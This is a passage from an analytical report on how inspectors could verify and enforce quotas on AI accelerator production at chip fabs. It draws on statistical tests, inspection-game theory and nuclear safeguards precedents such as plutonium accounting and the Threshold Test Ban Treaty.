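It would then exceed its quota in only one quarter out of 20, but would on average make 4.7% fewer chips than allowed. At about $31,000 per H100, the price the MIRI draft agreement implies, the 11,800-chip margin would cost about $370 million in sales a quarter. A fab that could accept an overrun only once in 100 quarters would have to aim 6.5% below its quota.

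A tolerance band could replace this margin. If the agreement ignored overruns of up to 12,300 chips, or 4.9%, the fab could aim for 250,000 and exceed the band in one quarter out of 20. But a fab with steadier production could use the band as extra quota. If its forecast uncertainty were 1.4%, it could aim for about 256,400 chips with the same risk. A fab that could stop exactly at the edge of the band would make 262,300 every quarter, about 49,000 extra chips a year.

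Longer quota periods allow a narrower margin. If the quota were 1 million chips a year and yield errors were independent from quarter to quarter, the forecast uncertainty for the year would be 1.5% and the fab would need to aim only 2.4% below its quota. Yield errors probably aren't independent, because a line that is cleaner than expected in one quarter tends to stay clean. But the fab can start fewer wafers once it sees the better yield. If it could correct for all yield errors except the last quarter's, it would need a margin of about 12,300 chips, or 1.2% of the annual quota.

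An annual quota is risky because a fab can use most of it early. It could make 300,000 chips in each of the first three quarters and promise to make only 100,000 in the last. If its government then left the agreement, the country would have 150,000 more chips than under an even schedule. A quarterly ceiling, such as 105% of a quarter's share, would limit this while leaving the fab some room to average out its errors.

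The cheapest solution for an honest fab is probably to control what happens to the surplus. If the fab aimed for 250,000 chips and had any surplus destroyed under supervision, half of all quarters would end with a surplus, averaging about 6,000 chips. The fab would therefore destroy about 3,000 chips a quarter on average and release about 247,000, nearly 9,000 more than if it relied on a safety margin.

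Letting the fab destroy surplus chips without penalty also encourages it to overproduce. If an extra die costs the fab a tenth of what it could earn by selling one, it would profit from starting many more wafers than the quota requires, in case yields are low. It would aim for about 260,000 chips a quarter and destroy roughly 10,000. This would comply with the agreement, but inspectors would have to guard a regular stream of working chips until they were destroyed. An agreement could prevent this by also limiting wafer starts.

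The fab could instead put surplus dies under seal and count them towards its next quota when it releases them. With about 10,000 dies in reserve, it could release 249,700 chips a quarter on average and destroy almost none. But a government that left the agreement could break the seals and use the whole reserve. Storing the dies unpackaged would delay a government that had not also stockpiled memory, because it would need memory stacks to use them.

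| Rule for honest surplus | Production target per quarter | Average chips released | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quota with a safety margin | 238,200 | 238,200 | Gives up 4.7% of the quota |
| Free band of 12,300 chips | 250,000 | 250,000 | Steadier fabs can make more than their quota |
| Annual quota, independent errors | 244,000 | 244,000 | Fab can use its quota early |
| Surplus destroyed | 250,000 | 247,000 | Fab may overproduce as insurance |
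| Surplus sealed for later quarters | Enough to keep a reserve of about 10,000 | 249,700 | Government can seize the reserve |

The fab can destroy, seal or carry over its surplus, so there is little reason for the tolerance band to cover forecast errors. The band then only has to cover what inspectors can't measure, so in this example it is about 4,100 chips wide instead of 12,300.

### Percentages, standard deviations or numbers of chips

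Negotiators would probably find a percentage easiest to agree on, but it ignores how accurately inspectors can measure each plant. A plant smaller than the hypothetical fab, for example, might have a quota of 25,000 chips and an inspector's uncertainty of 3%, or 750 chips.

| Band | Hypothetical fab | Smaller fab |
|---|---|---|
| 1.645% of the quota | 4,100 chips; 5% false alarms | 410 chips; 29% false alarms |
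| 1.645 standard deviations | 4,100 chips; 5% false alarms | 1,230 chips; 5% false alarms |
| 4,100 chips for every fab | 5% false alarms | 16% of the quota; almost no false alarms |

A percentage band also allows larger overruns at larger plants. Cochran reports that the unexplained difference at plutonium plants is typically 0.5–1% of the plutonium that passes through. At a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is half to all of the amount the IAEA considers enough for a nuclear weapon. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, so the same percentage there is enough for up to ten weapons a year.

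A band defined in standard deviations gives every honest fab the same false alarm probability, but it widens when the measurement gets worse. If the hypothetical fab obstructed its inspectors until their uncertainty doubled, its band would grow from 4,100 to 8,200 chips. Someone also has to estimate the standard deviation, and the fab benefits from a high estimate.

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) shows one way to reduce this problem. The agency compares plants' declared values with its own measurements, using more than 30 years of records. Experts from governments, laboratories and plants then agree on the accuracy that a typical plant or inspector should achieve under normal conditions. These targets are not legal requirements. An AI chip agreement could go further and use its target to calculate the band, so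 that a fab with poor measurements would face more false alarms instead of getting a wider band. Inspectors would have to meet the same target, or their errors would cause false alarms at honest fabs.

No comparable record exists for chip fabs, so the first bands would be based on little data. OIML corrects for this problem in an example about a laboratory that tests animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that also occurs naturally in some of them. The legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory estimates its standard deviation, 0.20, from ten samples, so OIML multiplies it by 1.83 instead of 1.645 and sets the limit for suspicion at 2.37. If inspectors at the hypothetical fab had estimated their 1% uncertainty from ten comparisons, the same correction would widen the band from 4,100 to about 4,600 chips.

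Systematic errors also change how often the test is wrong. Suppose the inspector's estimates are always 0.5% too high, while their random spread remains 1%. The chance of flagging an honest fab would rise from 5% to about 13%. If the estimates were 0.5% too low, a fab hiding 2,500 chips would be flagged only 13% of the time instead of 26%. A fab that knew the estimates were low could make 1,250 extra chips a quarter and still face only a 5% chance of being flagged.

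American power plants have to correct for this kind of error, but only in one direction. If a comparison with a reference method shows that a monitor reads systematically low, the plant must multiply its readings by a correction factor. If the monitor reads high, the plant can't reduce them, which gives it a reason to fix the monitor. A quota could use the same rule for the fab's own counting equipment, though it would be fairer to correct the inspector's estimates in both directions.

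A band set as a fixed number of chips comes closest to measuring the harm. But if measurement uncertainty is 2,500 chips, a fixed band of 1,000 would flag 34% of honest fabs. A fixed band per fab would also give companies a reason to split production among several fabs, since ten fabs with a band of 4,100 each could together exceed their quotas by 41,000 chips. The agreement could instead set a fixed band for each country and require inspectors to measure well enough to enforce it.

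A tolerance band, whatever its units, becomes extra quota if the fab faces no penalty for chips made within it. If inspectors could count exactly and ignored overruns of up to 4,100 chips, the fab could make 254,100 every quarter and gain 16,400 chips a year at no risk. Measurement error makes this riskier, but a test that looks at one quarter at a time would still miss most overruns of 2,500 chips, even repeated ones.

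The agreement can spare the fab an accusation over a small overrun and still deduct the excess from its next quota. If the fab declares 253,000 chips against a quota of 250,000, it could face no accusation but have a quota of 247,000 in the next quarter. It would gain only the use of 3,000 chips for three months. European Union fisheries law makes a similar distinction. The weight of fish that a skipper estimates in the logbook may generally differ from the true weight by up to 10%, because it is hard to weigh fish accurately at sea. But the weight recorded at landing is supposed to count against the quota. The tolerance therefore protects skippers from accusations over poor estimates without entitling them to 10% more fish.

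Hidden chips are harder to deduct from a later quota, because the inspector can only estimate how many there are. One option is to adjust the next quota, up or down, by the gap between the fab's estimated and declared output. An honest fab's quota would move by about 2,500 chips in a typical quarter, but the adjustments would average zero. A fab that hid 2,500 chips every quarter would lose 2,500 from its quota on average and gain nothing. This works only if the estimates have no systematic error, since an inspector whose estimates were always 1% too high would take 2,500 chips a quarter from an honest fab.

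### The case for zero tolerance

Some supporters of a strict regime could object that a band is unnecessary because inspectors can count chips. At nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids, the IAEA expects some unexplained difference in the amount of material because measurements are uncertain. Where all the material is in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and anything else indicates a problem to investigate. A chip fab looks more like the second kind of plant, because each die has a known position on a numbered wafer. With no band, a dishonest fab would also have no extra quota to use.

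Anti-doping rules also use zero tolerance for most prohibited substances. Under *Article R232-43 of the French Sports Code* (French Business Law), any amount in an athlete's sample is a violation unless the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has set a decision limit. The exceptions include substances that have an innocent source, such as salbutamol, an asthma medicine that athletes may inhale in limited doses. Its threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, but a laboratory reports a violation only above 1,200. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) explains that decision limits take measurement uncertainty into account. WADA keeps the limits in a separate technical document, and German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists a version dated 1 January 2026.

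An agreement could apply the same distinction to chips. The fab could document any innocent explanation for an accelerator missing from the register, so finding even one in an undeclared data centre could be a violation. A gap in an estimate of output would still need a limit that allows for chance.

Zero tolerance makes no allowance for mistakes by the people and machines that count the dies. In a manual on statistics for inspectors, the IAEA (1982) separates measurement errors from mistakes, in which someone reports a different value from the one measured. The usual formulas assume no mistakes. Counting dies involves little measurement error, but workers can misread a label or break a die while removing it from its film. If this affected one die in 10,000 at the hypothetical fab, inspectors would find about 50 discrepancies among the 513,450 dies tested each quarter. Inspectors who treated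 each one as a violation would accuse every fab every quarter, and officials would soon stop taking the accusations seriously.

Zero tolerance works better if the fab must explain every missing die but inspectors accuse it only when the number left unexplained exceeds a limit based on its normal rate of mistakes. That limit could be very small. If mistakes caused an average of 50 discrepancies a quarter and occurred independently, more than 75 would be very unlikely, so even 100 missing dies would justify a closer look. The 4,100-chip band would then apply only to the inspector's statistical estimate, not to the physical count.

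Food inspectors also confirm a suspicious result before they call it a violation. Under rules of the European Union (2022) on testing animals for drug residues, a screening method had to miss fewer than 5% of samples at the level of interest. The laboratory had to retest any suspicious sample with a second, confirmatory method, and the result counted as a violation only if it exceeded that method's decision limit.

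At the hypothetical fab, a screening test that missed only 5% of 2,500-chip overruns would need a limit 1,600 chips below the declaration, and would flag 74% of honest fabs. Flagging any estimate above the declaration would instead catch 84% of such overruns and flag half of honest fabs. Inspectors could then check the flagged quarters more accurately, with a standard deviation of 760 chips and a limit 1,250 chips above the declaration. If the errors of the two checks were independent, the inspectors would falsely accuse 2.5% of honest fabs and catch 80% of 2,500-chip overruns, compared with 5% and 26% for the single test. This would require a detailed check in half of all quarters, even if every fab were honest.

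### A treaty that excused slight breaches

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closest arms control precedent for an accidental overrun. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Designers can't predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, so a test planned for just under the limit might exceed it. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

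The understanding did not define "slight" or explain how to tell whether a breach was unintended. The Americans also had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of two, so a test at exactly 150 kilotons could look like one of 300. In 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit in several tests.

Many American seismologists disagreed, because they thought the estimates contained a systematic error. The United States had derived its yield formula largely from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so a Soviet explosion produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same yield. Without a sufficient correction, a test that complied with the limit could appear to exceed it. More tests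 couldn't settle the dispute, because the estimates would all contain the same error.

In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site with instruments placed close to the explosive. The results helped both sides calibrate their seismic estimates, and a new protocol in 1990 provided for on-site measurement of larger tests. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

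The parties to a chip agreement could do this calibration before the first quota took effect. Inspectors and the fab could independently count the same few hundred wafers, then compare their results with a complete physical count. The comparison would show whether the inspectors' method ran high or low and give both sides evidence for the standard deviation that sets the band. They would have to repeat the calibration for each new process and each large change in die size, because a method that is accurate for one product may be systematically wrong for another.

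## Detecting small overruns repeated over many periods

Calibration makes each estimate more trustworthy, but a fab can still hide extra chips equal to 1% of its quota every quarter, because that is no more than the inspector's usual error. Suppose the hypothetical fab declares 250,000 chips a quarter and makes 252,500. After two years it has hidden 20,000 chips. The simplest response is to repeat the one-period test every quarter, raising an alarm when the estimate exceeds the declaration by more than 4,100 chips. Each test has a 26% chance of catching the fab, so the chance of at least one alarm in eight quarters is 91%.

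An honest fab also takes the test eight times, and each time it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^8 = 34%

Among 20 honest fabs of this kind, about seven would face a false alarm within two years. Over ten years, each would have an 87% chance of at least one.

The inspector could raise the limit until the eight tests together have a 5% false alarm probability. Each test could then flag only 0.64% of honest fabs, which puts the limit at about 6,200 chips. The chance of catching the dishonest fab would drop to 7% a quarter, or 43% over the two years. Testing each quarter separately wastes evidence, because an estimate that is 3,000 chips too high never triggers an alarm, even if it follows many similar quarters.

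### Testing the running total

The inspector can instead add up the gaps between estimate and declaration and test the total. The hidden chips grow in proportion to the number of quarters. Independent errors grow more slowly, because some are high and others low. If each has a standard deviation of 2,500 chips, the standard deviation of their sum over n quarters is 2,500 × √n. For a fab that hides x chips a quarter,

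detection probability = Φ(n × x / (σ × √n) − 1.645)

Over eight quarters the total is 20,000 chips and its standard deviation is about 7,100, so the detection probability is Φ(2.83 − 1.645), or 88%. The false alarm probability is still 5%, because the inspector runs only one test in two years.

The total also gives an estimate of how much is missing. If the total is 20,000 chips, the inspector can say with 90% confidence that the fab hid between about 8,400 and 31,600. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (1985), a German report on plutonium accounting, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg point out that inspectors need such an estimate because they can't judge how serious the loss is from a positive test alone.

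Adding quarters together also removes some errors completely. An inspector uses the count of unfinished wafers on the line at the end of March as the starting stock for April. If that count is 80 wafers too high, it causes equal and opposite errors in the two quarters' accounts, which cancel in the total. Of all the counts of unfinished wafers over the two years, only the first and last affect the total.

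Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the plant's accounting data is genuine, as it would be if a thief were stealing from an honest operator. At a chip fab, the operator could falsify the data to hide an overrun, so the inspector has to base the gaps they add up on independent evidence, such as retested wafers or collected scrap.

### The limit set by systematic error

The 88% figure assumes that the inspector's errors are independent from quarter to quarter. Some will repeat. If the inspector uses the wrong cluster parameter to estimate yield, for example, the estimate will be off in the same direction every time. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the variance of a sum of n measurements as

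variance of the total = n × σ_R² + n² × σ_S²

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the random error and σ_S that of the systematic error. The systematic part grows with n² because the same error enters the sum n times.

Suppose a quarter of the hypothetical inspector's error variance is systematic. The systematic error then has a standard deviation of 1,250 chips, half that of the total error, and the random error has a standard deviation of about 2,170. Over eight quarters, the total error has a standard deviation of about 11,700 chips instead of 7,100. The detection probability is Φ(20,000 / 11,700 − 1.645), or 52%.

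As the number of quarters grows, the random part becomes negligible and the standard deviation of the total approaches n × σ_S. The number of quarters then cancels out:

highest possible detection probability = Φ(x / σ_S − 1.645) = Φ(2 − 1.645) = 64%

| Quarters added together | All errors independent | A quarter of the error variance systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 64% | 45% |
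| 8 | 88% | 52% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 59% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 61% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |

An inspector with this systematic error can't tell whether the fab is hiding 1% or the method overestimates by 1%, and more reports made with the same method don't help. To have a 95% chance of catching 2,500 chips a quarter, even with unlimited time, the inspector would need a systematic error of no more than 760 chips, or 0.3% of the quota.

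Reducing systematic error therefore helps more than collecting more reports. Observing the fab for four years instead of two would raise the detection probability from 52% to 58%. Halving the random error, which would take about four times as many retested wafers, would raise it to 61%. Halving the systematic error would raise it to 81%, and would raise the highest possible probability from 64% to 99%.

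A second way to raise the ceiling is to change the systematic error regularly. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a Sandia manual for nuclear accounting software, treats a systematic error as constant until the next calibration, when a new one replaces it. If the inspectors recalibrated every year against a fresh physical count, and each calibration erred independently, the detection probability would be 69% after two years and 96% after five. Recalibrating against the same flawed reference would not help, because it would reproduce the same error.

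Calibration before the first quota would help here too. *Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses*, another German study of nuclear accounting, proposes a similar period of extra surveillance, in which inspectors make sure that nothing goes missing, so any steady gap must come from measurement error. At the hypothetical fab, four quarters of complete physical counts would reduce the uncertainty about the bias from 1,250 to about 820 chips and raise the chance of detection over the following eight quarters from 52% to 72%.

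Without such a period, inspectors may mistake cheating for bias. Nuclear inspectors often predict each new gap from the earlier ones and test only the difference from the prediction. This works well if the diversion starts late. But if the hypothetical fab cheated from the first quarter, after two years inspectors using this method would attribute about 73% of the 2,500 hidden chips to a constant error, and only about 680 chips would still look unusual.

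### Tests that update every quarter

An inspector cannot test an eight-quarter total until the eight quarters are over. The inspector could check the running total every quarter against the usual limit, but the probability of at least one false alarm over the eight checks would then be about 16%. This is lower than the 34% for separate tests because successive totals share most of their data. Raising the limit from 1.645 to about 2.2 standard deviations would bring the false alarm probability back to 5%, but would reduce the probability of detection within two years from 88% to about 80%.

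The running total also carries old errors forward. Suppose the inspector's estimates for an honest fab happen to fall 8,000 chips short over the first year. If the fab then starts to cheat, it can hide 8,000 chips before the total even returns to zero.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score go below zero. Nuclear inspectors call it Page's test. It needs the gap between the inspector's estimate and the declaration, the standard deviation of that gap, and the size of overrun that the inspector most wants to catch. The update rule is

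new score = max(0, old score + gap − allowance)

The allowance is half the overrun of interest, or 1,250 chips if the inspector wants to catch 2,500. The score then falls by an average of 1,250 chips a quarter at an honest fab, until it reaches zero, and rises by the same amount on average at a fab that hides 2,500 chips a quarter. The inspector raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed limit of 10,000 chips, or four standard deviations.

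The table shows two illustrative years at the hypothetical fab. The gaps average 2,500 chips and vary by about as much as the inspector's errors would cause.

| Quarter | Estimate minus declaration | Running total | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,100 | −1,100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 1,650 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 3,100 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 4,600 | 7,700 | 5,050 |
| 5 | 400 | 8,100 | 4,200 |
| 6 | 3,700 | 11,800 | 6,650 |
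| 7 | 6,100 | 17,900 | 11,500 (alarm) |
| 8 | 2,100 | 20,000 | 12,350 |

No single quarter passes the 6,200-chip limit needed for eight separate tests, but the score passes 10,000 in the seventh quarter. The eight-quarter total is also well above its limit of about 11,600.

A CUSUM has no fixed end, so a false alarm probability for the whole test makes little sense. As Avenhaus and colleagues note, most tests that run forever will eventually accuse an honest plant. They therefore describe such tests by the average time until a false alarm and the average time until a real loss is detected. For the hypothetical fab these are:

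| Alarm limit | Quarters until a false alarm | Quarters to catch 1,250 chips a quarter | Quarters to catch 2,500 | Quarters to catch 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 chips | 120 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 chips | 340 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 12,500 chips | 930 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

With the middle limit, an honest fab would trigger a false alarm about once in 84 years, and a group of 20 honest fabs would trigger one about every four years. Separate quarterly tests with the same rate of false alarms would take 25 quarters on average to detect an overrun of 2,500 chips a quarter, about three times as long.

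Systematic error weakens the CUSUM too. If the inspector's estimates were always 0.5% too high, an honest fab's score would stop drifting downwards, and the average time until a false alarm would fall from 340 quarters to 27. If they were always 0.5% too low, a fab that hid 2,500 chips a quarter would go undetected for 27 quarters on average instead of 8.4.

The sequential likelihood ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, can reach a verdict of innocence as well as guilt. The inspector compares two explanations, that the fab hides nothing and that it hides 2,500 chips a quarter, and asks how much more probable the observed gaps are under the second. The logarithm of that ratio is

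log ratio = sum over all quarters of (gap − 1,250) / 2,500

This test needs the same inputs as a CUSUM, plus the two error probabilities the inspector will accept. For example, if the inspector accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest fab and a 12% chance of missing a dishonest one, the inspector raises an alarm when the log ratio reaches ln(0.88 / 0.05), or 2.87, and clears the fab when it falls to ln(0.12 / 0.95), or −2.07. Between these limits, the inspector waits for another quarter.

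By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of 4.6 quarters to reach a decision for a dishonest fab and 3.6 for an honest one, compared with eight for a fixed test with the same error probabilities. The actual average would be about three months longer, because the score moves in large steps and usually overshoots the limit it crosses. In the illustrative two years above, this test would also raise an alarm in the seventh quarter.

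A sequential ratio test ends once the fab is cleared, and the fab could start cheating the next day. The CUSUM avoids this because, as Burr and colleagues explain, it is a series of these tests. Each time the score falls to zero, the inspector in effect clears the fab and starts a new test. The CUSUM therefore never produces a final verdict. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that this is awkward for governments, which want regular statements that nothing has gone missing. Under a chip agreement, the inspector could issue a yearly statement and carry the score over to the next year.

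Bonner and colleagues compared 13 tests by simulating a year of monthly balances at a plant that processes nuclear fuel. When errors were mostly random, a running total detected a single large loss 91% of the time if it occurred in the first month, 64% in the sixth and 18% in the last, because the total by then contained a year of random errors. Page's test, applied to the same unadjusted balances, was much less sensitive to timing, with detection probabilities of 75%, 85% and 74%. No test was best against every pattern of loss.

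The simulations also show that systematic error makes small losses much harder to detect. With mostly random errors, the best possible test, designed for the exact loss pattern, detected a small loss spread evenly over the year 82% of the time. When Bonner and colleagues doubled the systematic error, this fell to 11% for a loss of the same size relative to the monthly error. They also simulated inspectors misjudging the size of their own errors. For one four-month loss, the running total's detection probability ranged from 11% to 92%, while Page's test on prediction errors stayed above 95%.

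### When the fab knows the test

So far we have assumed that the fab hides the same number of chips every quarter, but a fab that knows the test could choose a pattern to beat it. Game theorists study such contests as inspection games, in which an inspector chooses a test and the party under inspection chooses whether and how to cheat. Unlike an ordinary statistical test, which treats the data as a product of chance, an inspection game allows for an opponent who manipulates it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control research in the 1960s and describes its later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

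In the basic game, which Zamir's *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (1993) calls static, the operator fixes its whole diversion plan at the start, and the time of detection doesn't matter. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) notes that, under this assumption, the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation are enough to determine the inspector's best test.

The 1985 report by Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg gives the fab's best pattern and the inspector's best test when the fab wants to hide a fixed total, such as 20,000 chips in eight quarters. If the inspector knew how the fab spread the hidden chips over the quarters, the best test would give the most weight to the quarters where they stood out most clearly from the errors. The fab therefore hides more chips in quarters with larger errors, in proportion to each quarter's error variance plus the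 covariance of its error with the errors in all the other quarters. Against that pattern no quarter stands out, so the best test weights all quarters equally, which means testing the total.

Neither side can then gain by changing its plan. The test on the total has the same 88% chance of detection however the fab spreads the overrun, whether it hides 2,500 chips in every quarter or 20,000 in one. Any other test with the same false alarm probability would do worse against the fab's chosen pattern.

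When all quarters are equally hard to measure, a steady 1% overrun is the hardest pattern to detect. If the inspector's uncertainty doubled in one quarter, perhaps because a new process had just started, that quarter's error variance would be four times as large. To minimize the chance of detection, the fab would then hide about 7,300 of its 20,000 excess chips in that quarter and 1,800 in each of the others. The detection probability would fall from 88% to 78%. A fab therefore has a reason to make measurement difficult from time to time, and an agreement could require extra retesting whenever a process changes.

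According to Shoman, Avenhaus and the statistician John Jaech showed in 1981 that more frequent checks don't help if the operator spreads the loss out. Dividing a year into months, or a plant into sections, never raises the guaranteed chance of detecting a loss of a given size, and can lower it. In the hypothetical fab, eight separate tests caught the overrun 43% of the time, while a single test on the total caught it 88% of the time, with the same overall false alarm probability. Shoman adds that later work found the same limitation when some of the error is systematic. Smaller divisions do help inspectors find where and when a loss occurred.

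The static game leaves out the time a country would have to use hidden chips before a test on the two-year total. Suppose the fab hides all 20,000 chips in the first quarter. A quarterly test would almost certainly catch this at once, because the excess is eight standard deviations. A test on the two-year total would catch it 88% of the time, but 21 months later. According to the MIRI draft, 20,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the threshold for a prohibited training run, in about 14 hours. A country that planned to leave the agreement after a year would never face the two-year test.

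The total is the best test for detecting a loss eventually, but Avenhaus and colleagues found no test that is best for detecting one quickly. Burr and colleagues recommend running two CUSUMs side by side, one for slow losses and one for sudden ones. The hypothetical inspector could add a second score with an allowance of 3,750 chips and a limit of about 4,000. If the fab hid 7,500 chips in one quarter, the second score would raise an alarm in that quarter 46% of the time, compared with 7% for the first. Together, the two scores would produce a false alarm at an honest fab about once in 58 years, instead of once in 84 with the first score alone. Each additional test adds false alarms, so Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running every available test.

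A fab can also exploit fixed accounting periods by splitting an overrun across two of them. Burr and colleagues describe a plant that diverts half of its target late in one year and half early in the next, so that neither yearly total looks serious. If the hypothetical fab hid 2,500 chips in each of the last four quarters of one two-year period and the first four of the next, each total would contain only 10,000 hidden chips. The chance that at least one total would expose the overrun would be 65%, compared with 88% if all eight quarters fell in the same period. A CUSUM isn't divided into periods, so it doesn't have this weakness.

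A fab can still hide more chips before a CUSUM raises an alarm by cheating more slowly. If it hid 1,250 chips a quarter, it would go undetected for 27 quarters on average and collect about 33,000 chips, compared with 21,000 if it hid 2,500 a quarter. But this would take almost seven years, and the first chips would be old by then.

A fab that knew its score could avoid an alarm for a long time by cheating when the score was low and stopping when it was high. In the example, the fab had 6,650 points after the sixth quarter, and it could have behaved honestly for a year or so until the score came down. But if it hid more than about 1,250 chips a quarter on average over the long run, half the overrun that the inspector set out to catch, the score would still reach the limit. Inspectors could make the tactic harder by keeping the scores confidential.

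The inspector can make the rule public. The 2002 chapter on inspection games describes how an inspector can become the "leader" by announcing a test in advance and committing to it. Announcing a test on the total does not weaken it, because the probability of detection is the same however the fab spreads its overrun across periods. The fab would know that it faced an 88% chance of detection, and the inspector would want it to know that before it decided whether to cheat.

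### Comparing fabs

Inspectors who monitor several fabs can check each fab's reports against the others'. Suppose the hypothetical fab reports that its yield fell by 1% and blames a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits, that many fabs had bought. If the batch was the cause, other fabs that used it should have had a similar fall. If only one fab's yield fell, the inspector has a reason to ask for the failed dies.

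Comparing fabs can also cancel the inspector's own bias. If inspectors use the same method at five fabs of the same size, they make the same systematic error at each. Subtracting the average eight-quarter total of the other four fabs from the hypothetical fab's total removes this shared error. The subtraction adds some random error from the other fabs, but averaging across four keeps it small. If only the hypothetical fab is hiding 2,500 chips a quarter, the detection probability rises from 52% to 90%.

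This is the best case, because it assumes that all five fabs share the whole systematic error. If half of the error's variance were specific to each fab, for example because the fabs made dies of different sizes, the detection probability would be only 61%.

The method also assumes that the other fabs are honest. If they are hiding chips too, their average rises and the excess at each fab looks smaller.

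| Fabs out of five that hide 2,500 chips a quarter | Chance of flagging each dishonest fab by comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 5% |

If all five cheat equally, the comparison detects the cheating with only 5% probability, the same as its false alarm probability. The fabs could reach this point without a written agreement, by learning that nobody stands out as long as everyone hides about 1%.

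To guard against this, inspectors can also test the sum of all five fabs' totals. If each fab hides 2,500 chips a quarter, this test has a 61% chance of detecting it, compared with 52% for a test of a single fab. The gain is limited because the shared bias doesn't cancel in the sum, just as it doesn't cancel when one fab is tested over many quarters. Evidence with different errors would help more, such as the physical count of scrap or memory suppliers' records.

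Pooling works better than testing each fab separately when a government spreads a small diversion over its fabs and the inspectors' errors are independent. Suppose each of five fabs in a country hides 500 chips a quarter, together hiding as many as the hypothetical fab did alone. Separate two-year tests on each fab, with a 5% chance of any false alarm among the five, would detect this 18% of the time. A single test on the country's total would detect it 35% of the time. This applies Avenhaus and Jaech's result to fabs instead of periods, and is another reason to set a band for the whole country.

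Plants that run the same process on similar machines are the easiest to compare because they share most of their yield shifts, but they usually belong to the same company. Comparing TSMC's plants with one another could expose a manager who was selling chips on the side, but not overruns ordered by the company or its government. SMIC would have no obvious reason to cover for TSMC, but its process is so different that a change in its yield is weak evidence of what TSMC's should be.

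## What happens after an alarm: lessons from plutonium plants

An alarm means that the inspectors' figures and the fab's declaration disagree by more than chance would usually explain, but it doesn't show why. Suppose the hypothetical fab declares 250,000 accelerators and the inspectors estimate 256,000, a gap well beyond the 4,100-chip limit. The fab may have hidden 6,000 chips, the inspectors may have overestimated its yield, or the fab's test may have rejected thousands of working dies.

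Inspectors can tell these explanations apart only if they secure the evidence before the fab discards or alters it. They should seal the scrap and copy the test logs before they say how large the gap is, because a fab that knew it had to explain 6,000 chips could look for an excuse that accounts for that many. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a history of IAEA inspections at plants that extract plutonium, likewise advises that operators normally declare their own figures before seeing the inspectors' measurements. It also suggests keeping sensitive documents at the plant under both inspectors' and government seals, which would suit wafer maps and test logs that contain trade secrets.

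### From alarm to cause

| Step | If the estimate was too high | If the fab's test is too strict | If the fab hid the chips as scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount the sealed scrap | No dies missing | No dies missing | 6,000 dies missing or replaced with fakes |
| Retest a sample of the scrap | Almost no dies work | About 2.3% of dies work | Almost no dies work |
| Compare wafer maps with test logs | They agree | They agree | Some dies recorded as failures passed |
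| Interview staff | Accounts agree | Engineers can explain the strict limits | Accounts may conflict |
| Inspect again with another method | The gap shrinks | The gap remains | The gap remains |

Recounting the scrap is the most useful step and fairly quick. The scrap from 8,150 wafers is still on its backing film, so if one person can count a wafer's failed dies in a minute, four people would need a little over four working days. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the chance that a fab was hiding 2,500 chips from 10% to 37%. If a recount would expose nine out of ten such fabs, finding all the scrap in place would lower that chance to about 6%. The fab might still have taken chips from samples or unfinished lots, or passed off convincing fakes as scrap.

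Retesting can show that a gap is harmless. If 6,000 working dies are among the 263,450 failures, a random sample of 2,000 should contain about 46 of them. Inspectors could then estimate the total to within about 900 (one standard deviation). That would explain the gap, and the inspectors would already have custody of the working dies.

The logs help because a false entry has to agree with many other records to go unnoticed. Ehinger and Johnson describe a small German plant at Karlsruhe where inspectors copied readings from the paper chart recorders on 25 tanks. The recorders belonged to the operator, but falsifying many charts consistently would have taken great effort, and inspectors several times used the readings to resolve discrepancies. At a chip fab, a false wafer map would have to match the tester's log and the records of the machine that picks out good dies. If the tester stops at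 the first failure, a working die recorded as a failure might also have a suspiciously long test time.

Interviews are weaker evidence, especially if staff fear their employer or government, but someone who remembers mislabelling a lot could save days of searching. A second inspection is useful if its errors differ from those of the first.

### What accounting can detect at Rokkasho

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar discrepancies for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, so inspectors must measure volumes and concentrations instead of counting items. Their plutonium balance works like the account of dies and also leaves an unexplained difference.

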